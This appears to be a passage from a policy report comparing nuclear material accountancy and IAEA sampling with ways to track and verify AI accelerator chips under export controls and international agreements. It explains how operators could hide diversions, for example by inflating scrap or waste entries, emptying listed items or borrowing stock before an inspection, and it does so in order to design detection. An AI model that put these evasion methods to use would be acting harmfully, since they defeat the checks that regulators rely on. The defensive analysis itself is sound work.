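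The shipper's and receiver's entries can describe the same transfer and still differ in quantity. If the shipper's documents list 100 kilograms for a drum of uranium oxide and the receiver measures 95, the shipper/receiver difference is 5 kilograms. The receiver records this difference as an adjustment, so its book inventory reflects what it measured.

This is sound bookkeeping, but the adjustment removes the 5 kilograms before anyone calculates the MUF. A plant can therefore report a small MUF every year while its shipper/receiver differences build up in another column.

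### How large a loss the books can hide

The balance for one area over one period is:

MUF = opening physical inventory + increases − decreases − closing physical inventory

The first three terms make up the book inventory. A positive MUF means that the operator found less material than the book inventory, and a negative MUF means that the operator found more. In an area that holds only countable items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In an area that handles bulk material, MUF is almost never zero because all four terms contain measurement errors.

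The standard deviation of MUF measures how far the result would typically be from zero if nothing were missing. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the four squared errors. But errors shared by all the measurements do not average out. Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kilograms. A random error of 1 per cent, different for each batch, comes to 4 kilograms over the year. An error of 1 per cent from one badly calibrated tank, the same in every batch, comes to 80 kilograms, and taking more measurements with that tank won't reduce it.

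The standard example therefore applies 1 per cent to the whole flow. For a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the standard deviation of MUF is 80 kilograms. If inspectors want a false alarm no more than 5 per cent of the time, they set the alarm level 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kilograms. A real loss of 132 kilograms would trip that alarm only half the time, since measurement error is as likely to push the result down as up. To trip it 95 per cent of the time, a loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or about 263 kilograms (3.29 × 80). That is about 33 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms of plutonium. A loss of 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6.

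*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation for Japan's large Rokkasho plant in 1990 and got 246 kilograms.

The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects at each type of plant, using values it set in the 1970s from operating experience. These are 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1 per cent for plutonium at reprocessing plants and 25 per cent for separate waste stores. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) gives a range of 0.5 to 1 per cent of throughput for inventory differences at reprocessing plants. Even at 0.5 per cent, the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect in the example would be about 130 kilograms, or 16 significant quantities.

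Lyman argues for accepting more false alarms. The 5 per cent limit on them dates from the 1970s, and he notes that people now tolerate far more nuisance at airport security. The arithmetic limits how much this would help. The middle row below is the standard example, and the IAEA's glossary uses the stricter 1 per cent rate in its own.

| False-alarm rate | Alarm level | Loss caught 95% of the time |
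|---|---|---|
| 1% | 186 kg | 318 kg |
| 5% | 132 kg | 263 kg |
| 20% | 67 kg | 199 kg |

Inspectors who accepted a false alarm one year in five would still miss many losses of well over 100 kilograms.

Closing the books more often helps more. If the 1 per cent figure also held for a monthly balance, the standard deviation would be under 7 kilograms and the loss inspectors could detect would fall to about 22 kilograms. But with twelve tests a year at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, there is a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm during the year, and a thief can spread the removal over many months. The plant also has to estimate what is in its pipes and tanks each month while it keeps running. The IAEA calls this approach near-real-time accountancy.

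An operator can exploit these margins in several ways. He can take material without falsifying the records, hoping that the shortfall looks like measurement error. He can also inflate an entry that inspectors seldom check, such as waste or decay, until the MUF is small enough not to raise suspicion. Or he can take plutonium from a can and keep listing the can as full. In that case the MUF does not change, and only an inspector who measures the can will find the shortfall. For this reason the IAEA also calculates its own MUF from its inspectors' measurements.

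An operator that has diverted nothing can also report an alarming MUF. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder began sticking to the inside of the equipment soon after the plant started up in 1988. According to Lyman, the MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator had an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15 per cent, or some 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator agreed only after a campaign group in Washington made the figure public. The operator spent $100 million on the clean-out and new equipment, and by late 1996 the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

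### Tokai: 206 kilograms over twenty-five years

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger difference, between the shipper's and receiver's figures. The power company uses the fuel's history to calculate how much plutonium the spent fuel contains, and the reprocessing plant makes the first measurement after dissolving the fuel and collecting the solution in an input tank. In January 2003 Japan's government announced that these measurements had come to 206 kilograms less than the power companies' calculations since the plant opened in 1977. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the plant processed 1,003 tonnes of fuel and extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium over that time, so the difference was about 3 per cent.

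In April 2003 Japan's science ministry accounted for 147 of the 206 kilograms:

| Source of the difference | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Washed off filters into waste tanks without passing the input tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay between the reactor and the input tank, left out of the accounts before 1994 | 29 kg |
| Stuck to the chopped-up metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

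The 106-kilogram discrepancy arose from a badly drawn accounting boundary. Staff washed the filters that cleaned the dissolved fuel, and the washings carried plutonium straight to the high-level waste tanks by a route with no measurement point.

The IAEA had evidence of this well before 2003. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the Agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, and in 1998 the Agency told Japan that the results differed from the operator's declarations. Japan corrected the accounts five years later. The ministry conceded that this had taken too long.

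Lyman doubted that anyone could know the explained amounts to the kilogram, because plutonium in scrap tubing and highly radioactive waste is hard to measure. That is a fair criticism of the precision. The unexplained 59 kilograms is about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed, close to what the IAEA expects from measurement error alone, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA therefore had to rely partly on other evidence to be confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. The ministry listed some of that evidence: inspections, cameras and seals, checks on the plant's design, and visits to look for undeclared activity.

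### THORP: a leak that showed up in the accounts

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, had a real loss of material when a pipe cracked between the machines that clarified the dissolved fuel and one of the tanks where the plant first measured it. Solution leaked onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell that nobody could enter. The crack probably began to form around July 2004, and the leak grew sharply in January 2005.

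Less material was now reaching the tank than the reactor calculations predicted. In July and August 2004 the shipper/receiver difference for one batch of work went slightly outside its normal range, reaching 0.59 per cent against a limit of 0.45 per cent either way, according to Modern Power Systems. If that limit was two standard deviations, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred batches. According to the US Department of Energy, the safeguards staff were not concerned. In March 2005 the difference reached 3 per cent, and they put it down to an error in a complex calculation. They repeated the calculation in April and confirmed that 19 tonnes of uranium was missing.

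The plant's other instruments did no better. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a level gauge in the cell had been stuck for some time, and that its reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres when staff reset it. Operators had also failed to respond properly to samples from the bottom of the cell that contained uranium.

Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kilograms of plutonium. Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kilograms. By either estimate, at least twenty significant quantities of plutonium were unaccounted for, and the company learned of the leak at least eight months after it started.

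In 2001, THORP's owner and the European inspectors claimed that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at the plant. After the leak, the company's own review concluded that the accounting system was designed to produce overall balances and could not track material promptly. Lyman treats this as a broken promise, and the dates support him. Still, the accounts did reveal the leak, while the safety instruments failed. In the summer of 2004 the staff had a figure outside its limits, but no rule required them to find out why.

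### Counting chips one by one

Accelerators are counted as individual items, so a chip ledger has no measurement error of this kind. In this invented example, a company starts the year with 10,000 chips, and its accounts use the layout of a material balance report.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening count | 10,000 |
| Received | + 2,400 |
| Shipped | − 1,100 |
| Scrapped | − 60 |
| Book inventory | 11,240 |
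| Closing count | 11,215 |
| Difference | 25 |

For plutonium, an inspector would compare the difference with its standard deviation and might stop there, but a chip inspector can ask for the serial numbers. The difference of 25 may be the net result of a larger number of discrepancies. Suppose 31 chips on the books are missing from the floor, and 6 chips on the floor are missing from the books. The company finds that a supplier had replaced 6 faulty chips with new ones, which explains 6 entries on each list. Another 12 are at a repair depot, and nobody had recorded the shipment. Nine were in switched-off servers, which the scanning software could not detect. That leaves 4 chips, about 0.04 per cent of the stock, that somebody has lost, stolen or sold.

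A matching total is weak evidence without serial numbers. A company could ship out 300 new chips without recording it, put 300 old ones in the racks, and still pass a simple count. Comparing serial numbers would show that 300 recorded chips were missing and 300 unrecorded ones were present.

Chip accounts would still produce false alarms, caused by human error instead of measurement error. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, this company's books would contain about eleven errors, and a register of ten million chips would contain ten thousand. An authority could not investigate them all at once, but it could look first for patterns that clerical errors don't explain, such as missing chips that all came from one delivery, passed through one reseller, or belong to the newest model.

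### Who files records of chip transfers

In 2026 the chip trade has no equivalent of the IAEA's three reports. For a licensed shipment from the United States, the exporter or its agent files an electronic export declaration, which covers the goods, their quantity and value, and the foreign recipient, but does not require serial numbers. The buyer declares the import to its own country's customs service. The two countries therefore hold separate records of the sale, in different categories, and no common body receives both. The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese figures for the server trade shows how much two customs records may differ when nobody matches them.

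Official records become sparser after a chip is delivered. US rules still apply when a foreign company sends a controlled chip to a third country or transfers it to someone else in the same country, but the authorities depend on that company to tell them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in 2025, would require licence holders to report credible signs that chips had been diverted, but these reports would not provide a running record of transfers.

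In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes the closest equivalent to a safeguards report, a "Hardware Inventory Report" modelled on the physical inventory listing. AI developers or data-centre operators would confidentially list their chips, along with processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling. She rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central authority with the power to demand it.

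Her design has two gaps that the IAEA's practice would fill. The report would list hardware "in use", which leaves out chips in crates, in spare-parts stores and out for repair, where a chip is easiest to lose. A listing also shows only what the holder has on one day. Without reports of the changes between listings, nobody can work out what the holder should have.

In a matched system, the seller would report the serial numbers, the buyer and the date of dispatch, and the buyer would report the serial numbers that arrived and the building they went to. If the seller listed 2,400 chips and the buyer 2,388, the authority could identify the twelve missing chips by serial number and ask both companies about them. A dispatch with no matching receipt suggests that the chips were diverted in transit or that the buyer has not filed. If a receipt has no matching dispatch, that suggests the seller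 is outside the scheme or the chips had disappeared from another company's account. Server assemblers and distributors would also have to file, or the records would stop matching at the first company that handled the chips without reporting them.

### Checking filings against corporate records

Two colluding companies can file matching records of a sale that never took place, so an authority would also need evidence from outside the ledger. Corporate records are an obvious source because companies file them for other purposes, such as complying with tax and company law.

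Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes two checks that she thinks could be working within about a year. Exporters would use specialised software to search company filings for hidden links between a buyer and organisations on the US Entity List, which need special licences. They would also compare the declared use of the chips with public evidence of the customer's line of business. For example, a company that says it will train language models, but whose only registered activity is wholesale furniture, would need to explain the mismatch.

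Annual accounts can also show whether a company is large enough to have bought its chips. At $30,000 each, the chips in the ledger above would have cost more than $300 million. If that company's last balance sheet shows total assets of $20 million, either the filing is wrong or somebody else paid for the chips. The test can mislead when chips are leased, because they may appear in the leasing company's accounts, and a new company may not have published any accounts to check. Accounts also come out once a year at best, so a reseller could have moved the hardware long before they appear.

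Avellar says her search for hidden links can screen buyers before a sale but cannot monitor chips afterwards. It tests whether the buyer is plausible, much as the IAEA compares a plant's output with its capacity. A shell company with a clean history can pass, and the chips can leave the next day. It is also unclear who should run the search. An exporter has the customer's details but wants to make the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces these controls, has a small budget and outdated technology, and Avellar doubts that the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough to fix this. She suggests using independent auditors accredited by the Bureau, but no such accreditation exists yet.

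### Repair, resale and scrap

Under the model agreement, safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become practicably irrecoverable. An owner's decision to stop using the material does not end them. If the material could still be recovered but the State thinks recovery is not worth the trouble for now, the State must consult the IAEA about which measures should continue.

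The inventory codes apply the same caution to waste and exempted material. Waste that the operator has measured and disposed of, in a form unfit for further nuclear use, counts as a decrease in inventory. Waste that the operator cannot recover at present but keeps in storage is removed from the area's inventory but stays under safeguards. The IAEA can exempt small quantities from safeguards, and it can later cancel the exemption and return the material to the inventory.

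A chip sent for repair should move from the owner's account to the depot's and back. If the depot returns a different chip, the register should link the new serial number to the old one and show where the faulty chip went. A resale should be recorded as a shipment and a receipt, and the seller should remain responsible until the buyer has filed. Sales to buyers outside the scheme are harder. If nuclear material will not be under safeguards in the country receiving it, the exporting State has to arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA. Chip sellers could be required to obtain a similar confirmation, although it would show only that the chips had arrived.

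Scrapping is the easiest entry to abuse. In the ledger above, the company recorded 60 scrapped chips and came up 25 short. Had it recorded 85, the books would have balanced and the shortfall would have gone unnoticed. The IAEA watches waste entries at reprocessing plants for the same reason. A chip register could accept a scrapping entry only with serial numbers and evidence of destruction, such as an approved recycler's certificate that it had crushed the processors.

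A broken accelerator board may still hold a working processor, which a repair shop can sometimes move to another board. Accelerators therefore need more careful records than most old hardware, which owners are right to say they can wipe and sell without this trouble. A register could borrow the category of stored waste for these cases. If an owner kept a broken accelerator for parts, it would come off the count of working chips but stay on the list until somebody destroyed it.

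## Choosing a detection goal and inspecting a sample

A plant's nuclear material accounts can balance even if a can they list is empty, so IAEA inspectors also test the items themselves. Because inspectors cannot measure everything in every plant, the Agency has to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Those choices determine how many items an inspector selects and how carefully she measures them.

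### How much material matters, and how soon

The size of the loss comes from the significant quantity, which the IAEA sets for each material.

| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low enriched uranium (below 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
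| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

These figures allow for the material that a weapon-maker would lose in conversion and machining, so they are larger than the amount in a finished bomb. The figure for low enriched uranium is higher because a State would have to enrich it further, losing some uranium-235 to the tails. The cylinder of 4 per cent uranium that arrived at the fuel factory holds about 60 kilograms of uranium-235, or four-fifths of a significant quantity.

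Some weapons experts think 8 kilograms of plutonium is too high a threshold. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy has declassified a statement that 4 kilograms can be enough for a bomb.

How soon inspectors must notice a loss depends on the form of the material. The IAEA estimates that a State with everything else ready could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. Pure oxides of either would take one to three weeks. Spent fuel would take one to three months because the State must first extract the plutonium. Low enriched uranium would take three to twelve months. These conversion times exclude the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

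The Agency used these estimates to set timeliness goals. Inspectors traditionally aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low enriched or natural uranium. The IAEA said in the 2001 edition of its glossary that detection time should roughly match conversion time. A one-month goal is too slow for plutonium metal, because a State that took some the day after an inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the next one. Cochran quoted the Agency's own definitions when he questioned whether its detection was timely. Cameras and seals can cover some of the time between visits, but the one-month goal is still longer than plutonium metal's conversion time.

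Inspectors also have to allow for gradual diversion. A State can take 8 kilograms of plutonium in one night, or 700 grams a month for a year. Visits during the year are meant to catch sudden losses, and the annual material balance helps catch gradual ones.

### What State-level planning changed

The Agency used to apply these goals in much the same way everywhere. Its Safeguards Criteria, which staff developed between 1988 and 1995, set how often inspectors should visit each type of facility and how much they should verify there, given the amount and type of material. The Criteria were based on the assumption that any State might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so similar plants in different States received similar inspections.

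Under the current approach, IAEA staff base their plans on each State's possible routes to a weapon, each of which ends at one significant quantity of metal. For example, a State might divert spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and make plutonium metal at a hidden site. Staff then set targets for the steps, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. The IAEA now defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the route. Inspectors have more time if the State would first have to build a reprocessing plant than if it already has one.

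The Agency also adjusts its plans for six State-specific factors, including the State's fuel cycle, its cooperation and whether inspectors can arrive at short notice. The IAEA published its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) because Member States wanted to know more about the method. The Agency maintains that the method gives neither side new rights or obligations. The IAEA (2020) reports that by the end of 2019 it had State-level approaches for 131 States, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in States with comprehensive agreements, counted in significant quantities.

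The Agency now does fewer checks at some declared plants in States for which it has drawn the broader conclusion. This frees inspectors for places where a diversion would be quicker or easier. But if the conclusion about a State is wrong, the reduced checks make the mistake harder to find.

### How many cans to open

Detection probability is the chance that the planned checks would reveal a diversion of a stated size if one took place. The IAEA commonly plans samples for a probability of 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) or 90 per cent (high). Even the medium level is a serious risk for a State that has to get through several inspections, because its chance of escaping three in a row is one in eight.

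Before selecting a sample, the inspector sorts the listed items into groups called strata, so that the items in each stratum contain similar amounts of the same kind of material. A store of plutonium oxide might be one stratum and a rack of fresh fuel another.

Suppose a store lists 200 cans, each with 2 kilograms of plutonium. To obtain 8 kilograms, a thief would have to empty four of them. If the inspector selects n cans at random from the N on the list, any one empty can escapes selection with a probability of 1 − n/N. The chance that all d empty cans escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b, the chance of missing them that the Agency is willing to accept, and solving for n gives:

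n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

The inspector rounds the result up. For the 200 cans, she would select 11 at the low level, 32 at the medium and 88 at the high. If the significant quantity were 4 kilograms, the thief would have to empty only two cans, and she would need to select 137 cans at the high level.

The formula is slightly cautious. With 88 cans sampled, the exact chance of missing all four empty ones is 9.6 per cent instead of 10. Krieger and Burr examined the difference between the exact and approximate methods for the IAEA, where both worked, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

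The assumption that every can in the group holds the same amount is less safe. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models an operator who takes a significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible, starting with the fullest. If two cans held 4 kilograms each, emptying those two would be enough, and a sample size calculated from the average amount per can would be too small.

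### Empty, half-empty and slightly false

A thief can also take a little from many cans. The IAEA calls an item from which all or most of the material is missing a gross defect. An item that has lost a substantial fraction is a partial defect, and one that has lost only a small fraction is a bias defect. For the same 8 kilograms and a 90 per cent detection probability, the sample changes like this:

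| Taken from each can | Cans affected | Cans to select | What the measurement must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4 | 88 | Whether plutonium is present at all |
| Half | 8 | 51 | A shortfall of 50 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 200 | 3 | A shortfall of 2 per cent |

In the last case every can is false, so one can would be enough, but the approximation gives three.

An inspector can look for empty items with a quick yes-or-no test. For spent fuel under water, she can use a viewer that shows the ultraviolet glow of irradiated fuel. To find a half-empty can, she needs an instrument that measures the amount of material. For a shortfall of 2 per cent, she may have to weigh the can and send a sample to a laboratory. She doesn't know whether a thief would have emptied a few items or taken a little from many, so she often runs the quick test on many items, measures some of them more accurately,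 and sends samples from only a few for analysis.

### Comparing the operator's figure with the inspector's

For each can she measures, the inspector subtracts her result from the operator's declared value and divides by the declared value. If the operator declares 2.00 kilograms and she finds 1.96, the difference is 2 per cent. Suppose the comparison has a random error of 1 per cent and a further error of 0.5 per cent, perhaps from calibration, that is the same for every can. Together these give a standard deviation of about 1.1 per cent, so a 2 per cent difference in one can could be measurement error.

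Now suppose that she measures 25 cans and the average difference is still 2 per cent. The random error of the average falls to 0.2 per cent, but the shared error remains 0.5 per cent, so the standard deviation is about 0.54 per cent. The difference is now nearly four standard deviations, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

She then multiplies the average shortfall of 40 grams by the 200 cans in the store and gets 8 kilograms, a significant quantity. The IAEA calls this projected total the D statistic. Subtracting it from the operator's MUF gives the inspector's estimate of the MUF.

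The Agency judges which operator-inspector differences are normal by looking at those from many earlier inspections. An operator who had overstated the contents from the beginning would have helped set the standard for what looks normal, so inspectors also need reference materials that the operator did not supply.

### The same arithmetic for a list of chips

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, and an authority wants a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry if 1,000 of the chips are missing or false. With N = 100,000, d = 1,000 and b = 0.05, the formula gives 300 checks. If only 100 entries are false, it gives about 2,950. At this level of confidence, the authority needs to check roughly 3/d of the list, so a sample would contain about three false entries on average.

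The inspector has to randomly choose which chips to check, from a list that the holder can no longer change. If one hall in ten is off limits, a dishonest holder can assign all the missing chips to that hall, and no number of checks elsewhere will find them. At some fuel factories, operators file their production data in an electronic "mailbox" in near real time. IAEA inspectors then arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates and compare the filed data with what they find.

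The calculation also assumes that the State gets no warning of an inspection. For routine inspections, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some visits unannounced. A State could use the time to borrow material from another plant, so the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once. AI accelerators are easier to borrow because they need no radiation shielding and fit in an ordinary lorry.

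The 95 per cent chance also depends on the check detecting a false chip every time. If it detected only one in five, the 300 checks would have a 45 per cent chance of finding any. Even checking the entire register would not find a fake that always passes.

With chips, it would be a mistake to count every accelerator in a server as a separate check. An inspector who opened 38 servers would see about 300 accelerators, but if the false ones filled whole servers, her chance of finding any would be only 32 per cent. She would need to select nearly 300 servers to meet the detection goal. The IAEA plans for the same problem with fuel assemblies stored in baskets by sampling the baskets first and then the assemblies inside them.

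### How many chips make a significant quantity

The significant quantity is based on physics, whereas any equivalent for chips would depend on a judgement about which uses matter. Existing thresholds come mainly from export control. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s.

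The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres collectively when they share computing resources or workloads, and that it can take effect when a centre changes how it uses chips it already has. A detection goal for chips should also cover all the computing power that one party controls, because a company could stay below a goal set for each building by using several sites.

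Older thresholds no longer apply. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have let a buyer in a middle tier of countries import 1,700 H100s without a licence. It also set a limit of 50,000 per country for buyers without special approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The government never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). In March 2026, Tom's Hardware also reported a proposal for tiers beginning at 1,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Buyers between the two could have faced on-site inspections.

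Another possible threshold comes from research on hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most undeclared sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them. With concealment, sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection. The table shows how many checks each threshold would require for a 95 per cent chance of detection, assuming every chip is an H100 and the authority treats the whole register as one group.

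| Threshold | Chips | Checks in a register of 100,000 | Checks in a register of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, 2026 | 750 | 399 | 79,700 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, licence-free purchase (rescinded) | 1,700 | 177 | 35,200 |
| Undeclared sites mostly detectable without concealment | 10,000 | 30 | 6,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, country limit (rescinded) | 50,000 | 6 | 1,200 |

*How to Catch a GPU* argues that a lower threshold does not by itself weaken controls on chips already known to exist, because the system monitors each chip individually. If inspectors check a sample instead, halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of checks needed. Faster chips also increase the number of checks, because fewer of them are needed to reach the threshold. If each chip had the computing power of five H100s, 150 chips would reach the threshold of 750 H100-equivalents, and the register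 of 100,000 chips would need about 1,980 checks.

The threshold could instead come from the activity that an agreement prohibits. If training achieves 35 per cent of an H100's 990 trillion operations a second, one chip completes about 2.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 37,000 H100s for 90 days or about 9,000 for a year.

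A detection goal should therefore specify chips multiplied by time, not only a number of chips. A threshold of 750 chips is hard to justify for detecting large training runs, because it would require tens of thousands of checks a year worldwide, and a cheater could more easily hide 10,000 chips at an undeclared site. A threshold that low could still make sense for detecting smaller uses, such as running an existing model.

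### How often to check chips

Diverted plutonium has to be made into metal components before it can be used in a weapon, but a smuggled AI chip works as soon as its new owner installs it. If the aim is to stop someone running an existing model, the equivalent of conversion time is close to zero, and no realistic inspection schedule would be fast enough.

A large training run takes weeks or months, which gives inspectors more time. In the register of 20 million chips, an authority could look for the 90-day run with about 1,600 checks every quarter, or for the year-long run with about 6,500 checks once a year. Both schedules require about the same number of checks per year, but an authority that inspects once a year might discover the 90-day run nine months after it ended.

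Late discovery also recovers less with chips than with plutonium. Inspectors who find stolen plutonium before a State has used it can still return it to safeguards. If they find the chips after training has finished, the owner may already have copied the model to other computers.

### Proposals for sampling chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an inspection scheme to detect forbidden training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights, the numbers a model learns, from the chip's memory. Inspectors would later examine the logs of a random sample of chips. The developer would have to keep a record of the training data and settings, so that inspectors could confirm that a permitted run had produced the saved weights. Governments would track chips through the supply chain, because a company could otherwise do forbidden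 training on chips it hadn't declared.

This is more ambitious than testing an ownership record, because the logs would record what a chip had been used for. The scheme depended on security features missing from many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold in 2023, and no government has adopted it.

Later proposals separated the checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that devices outside the chips could record random samples of the data passing between servers, and inspectors could re-run random segments of training. A verifier would also check the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts at the factories, with inspectors, cameras and inventory audits, which it rates as feasible within a year. Inspectors would also test a few randomly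 selected chips to confirm that they match the approved design.

If no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require the owner to switch off the hardware. It would also require continual verification, by inspectors or other approved means, that the hardware stays off.

Avellar proposes a way to sample chips without inspectors on site. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers at random and ask the holders to send those chips to a nearby verification centre, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would compare the chips with the export records, then send the chips back. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock. A holder who failed to send in a selected chip would face an investigation or an on-site inspection.

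The staff could examine the chip with their own equipment, away from the owner's building. But the request also gives the holder notice, and a holder with a well-organised supplier might be able to bring a chip back from a neighbouring country in two days. A returned chip therefore shows only that the holder could get it by the deadline. The deadline would have to be shorter than the time needed to retrieve a chip from the nearest prohibited country.

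### Who checks exported chips today

No international inspectorate counts AI chips. The United States carries out end-use checks on some of the goods it exports. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries for fiscal year 2025, 54 before BIS decided on a licence and 1,786 after shipment. Export control officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88 per cent of them. The total covers every kind of controlled good, from aircraft parts to machine tools, and BIS does not publish a separate figure for chips.

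There is no good way to turn 1,840 visits into a detection probability. One visit may cover a single machine or a warehouse full of servers. Officers also have reason to choose sites where they suspect a problem. Choosing sites this way finds more per visit than random selection would, but it can't show how much diversion there is at sites nobody suspects. An authority would also need some random checks.

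The agency's staff is small for the task. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024, up from 403 in 2013. In its 2026 budget request, BIS (2025) called end-use checks a critical element of its efforts and asked for $239 million for its defence-related work, about twice the 2024 amount.

The investigation of Megaspeed, the cloud provider with the gap in its chip numbers, shows how such a check can happen. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. American officials visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities the next month. They requested the supplier's records before visiting the site, as in an IAEA inspection, but the visit came at least five months after the case opened.

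### The March 2026 charges

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send servers containing controlled AI chips to China without a licence. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought the servers, worth about $2.5 billion, in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. The charges remain unproven. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirms that the three were associated with the company and that the company is not a defendant.

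The indictment alleges that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. If a server with eight accelerators cost $300,000, that would be more than 13,000 accelerators in about three weeks, far above the 750-chip threshold. Yearly inspections would have been too slow to stop shipments at that pace.

The prosecutors also allege that the defendants took steps to deceive an audit by the manufacturer and an inspection by the Commerce Department.

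Even if the allegations fail in court, inspectors should verify the item itself, not only its label. An IAEA inspector reads the number on a can to identify it, then measures what is inside. Similarly, a chip inspector could choose a server at random, disconnect it from outside networks and have it run a calculation she supplies. She could count the accelerators that respond and compare their speed with that of the declared model. This would expose a server that is empty, partly filled, or fitted with slower chips than declared. Reading a cryptographic identity from the processor would add evidence.

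Such a test takes longer than reading serial numbers, so an officer with a fixed number of days would complete fewer. The longer test is usually still the better choice. Sixty tests that always recognise a false server are about as likely to find one as 300 that recognise one in five.

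## Keeping track between inspections with seals, cameras and on-chip attestation

An inspector who weighs a can of plutonium has to weigh it again on her next visit unless she secures it before she leaves, because somebody could have emptied it in between. The IAEA avoids most of this repeated work by preserving continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that previously verified information about an item is still true.

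The IAEA calls these methods containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, lids and casks that nobody can get through without leaving a trace, usually with seals on the parts that open. Surveillance means watching, mostly with cameras and sensors. In 2025 the Agency had nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals across nearly 3,000 field activities. For 2021 it reported verifying about 27,900 seals. Both seal figures count checks, so they depend on how often inspectors could get into the plants as well as on how many seals were in place. In Iran, for example, the attacks of June 2025 led to the suspension of all inspection work, according to the IAEA (2025).

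### What a seal preserves

A seal is meant to make sure that the inspector finds out if someone opens it. Unlike a lock, it isn't meant to keep people out, and anyone with wire cutters can open a wire seal.

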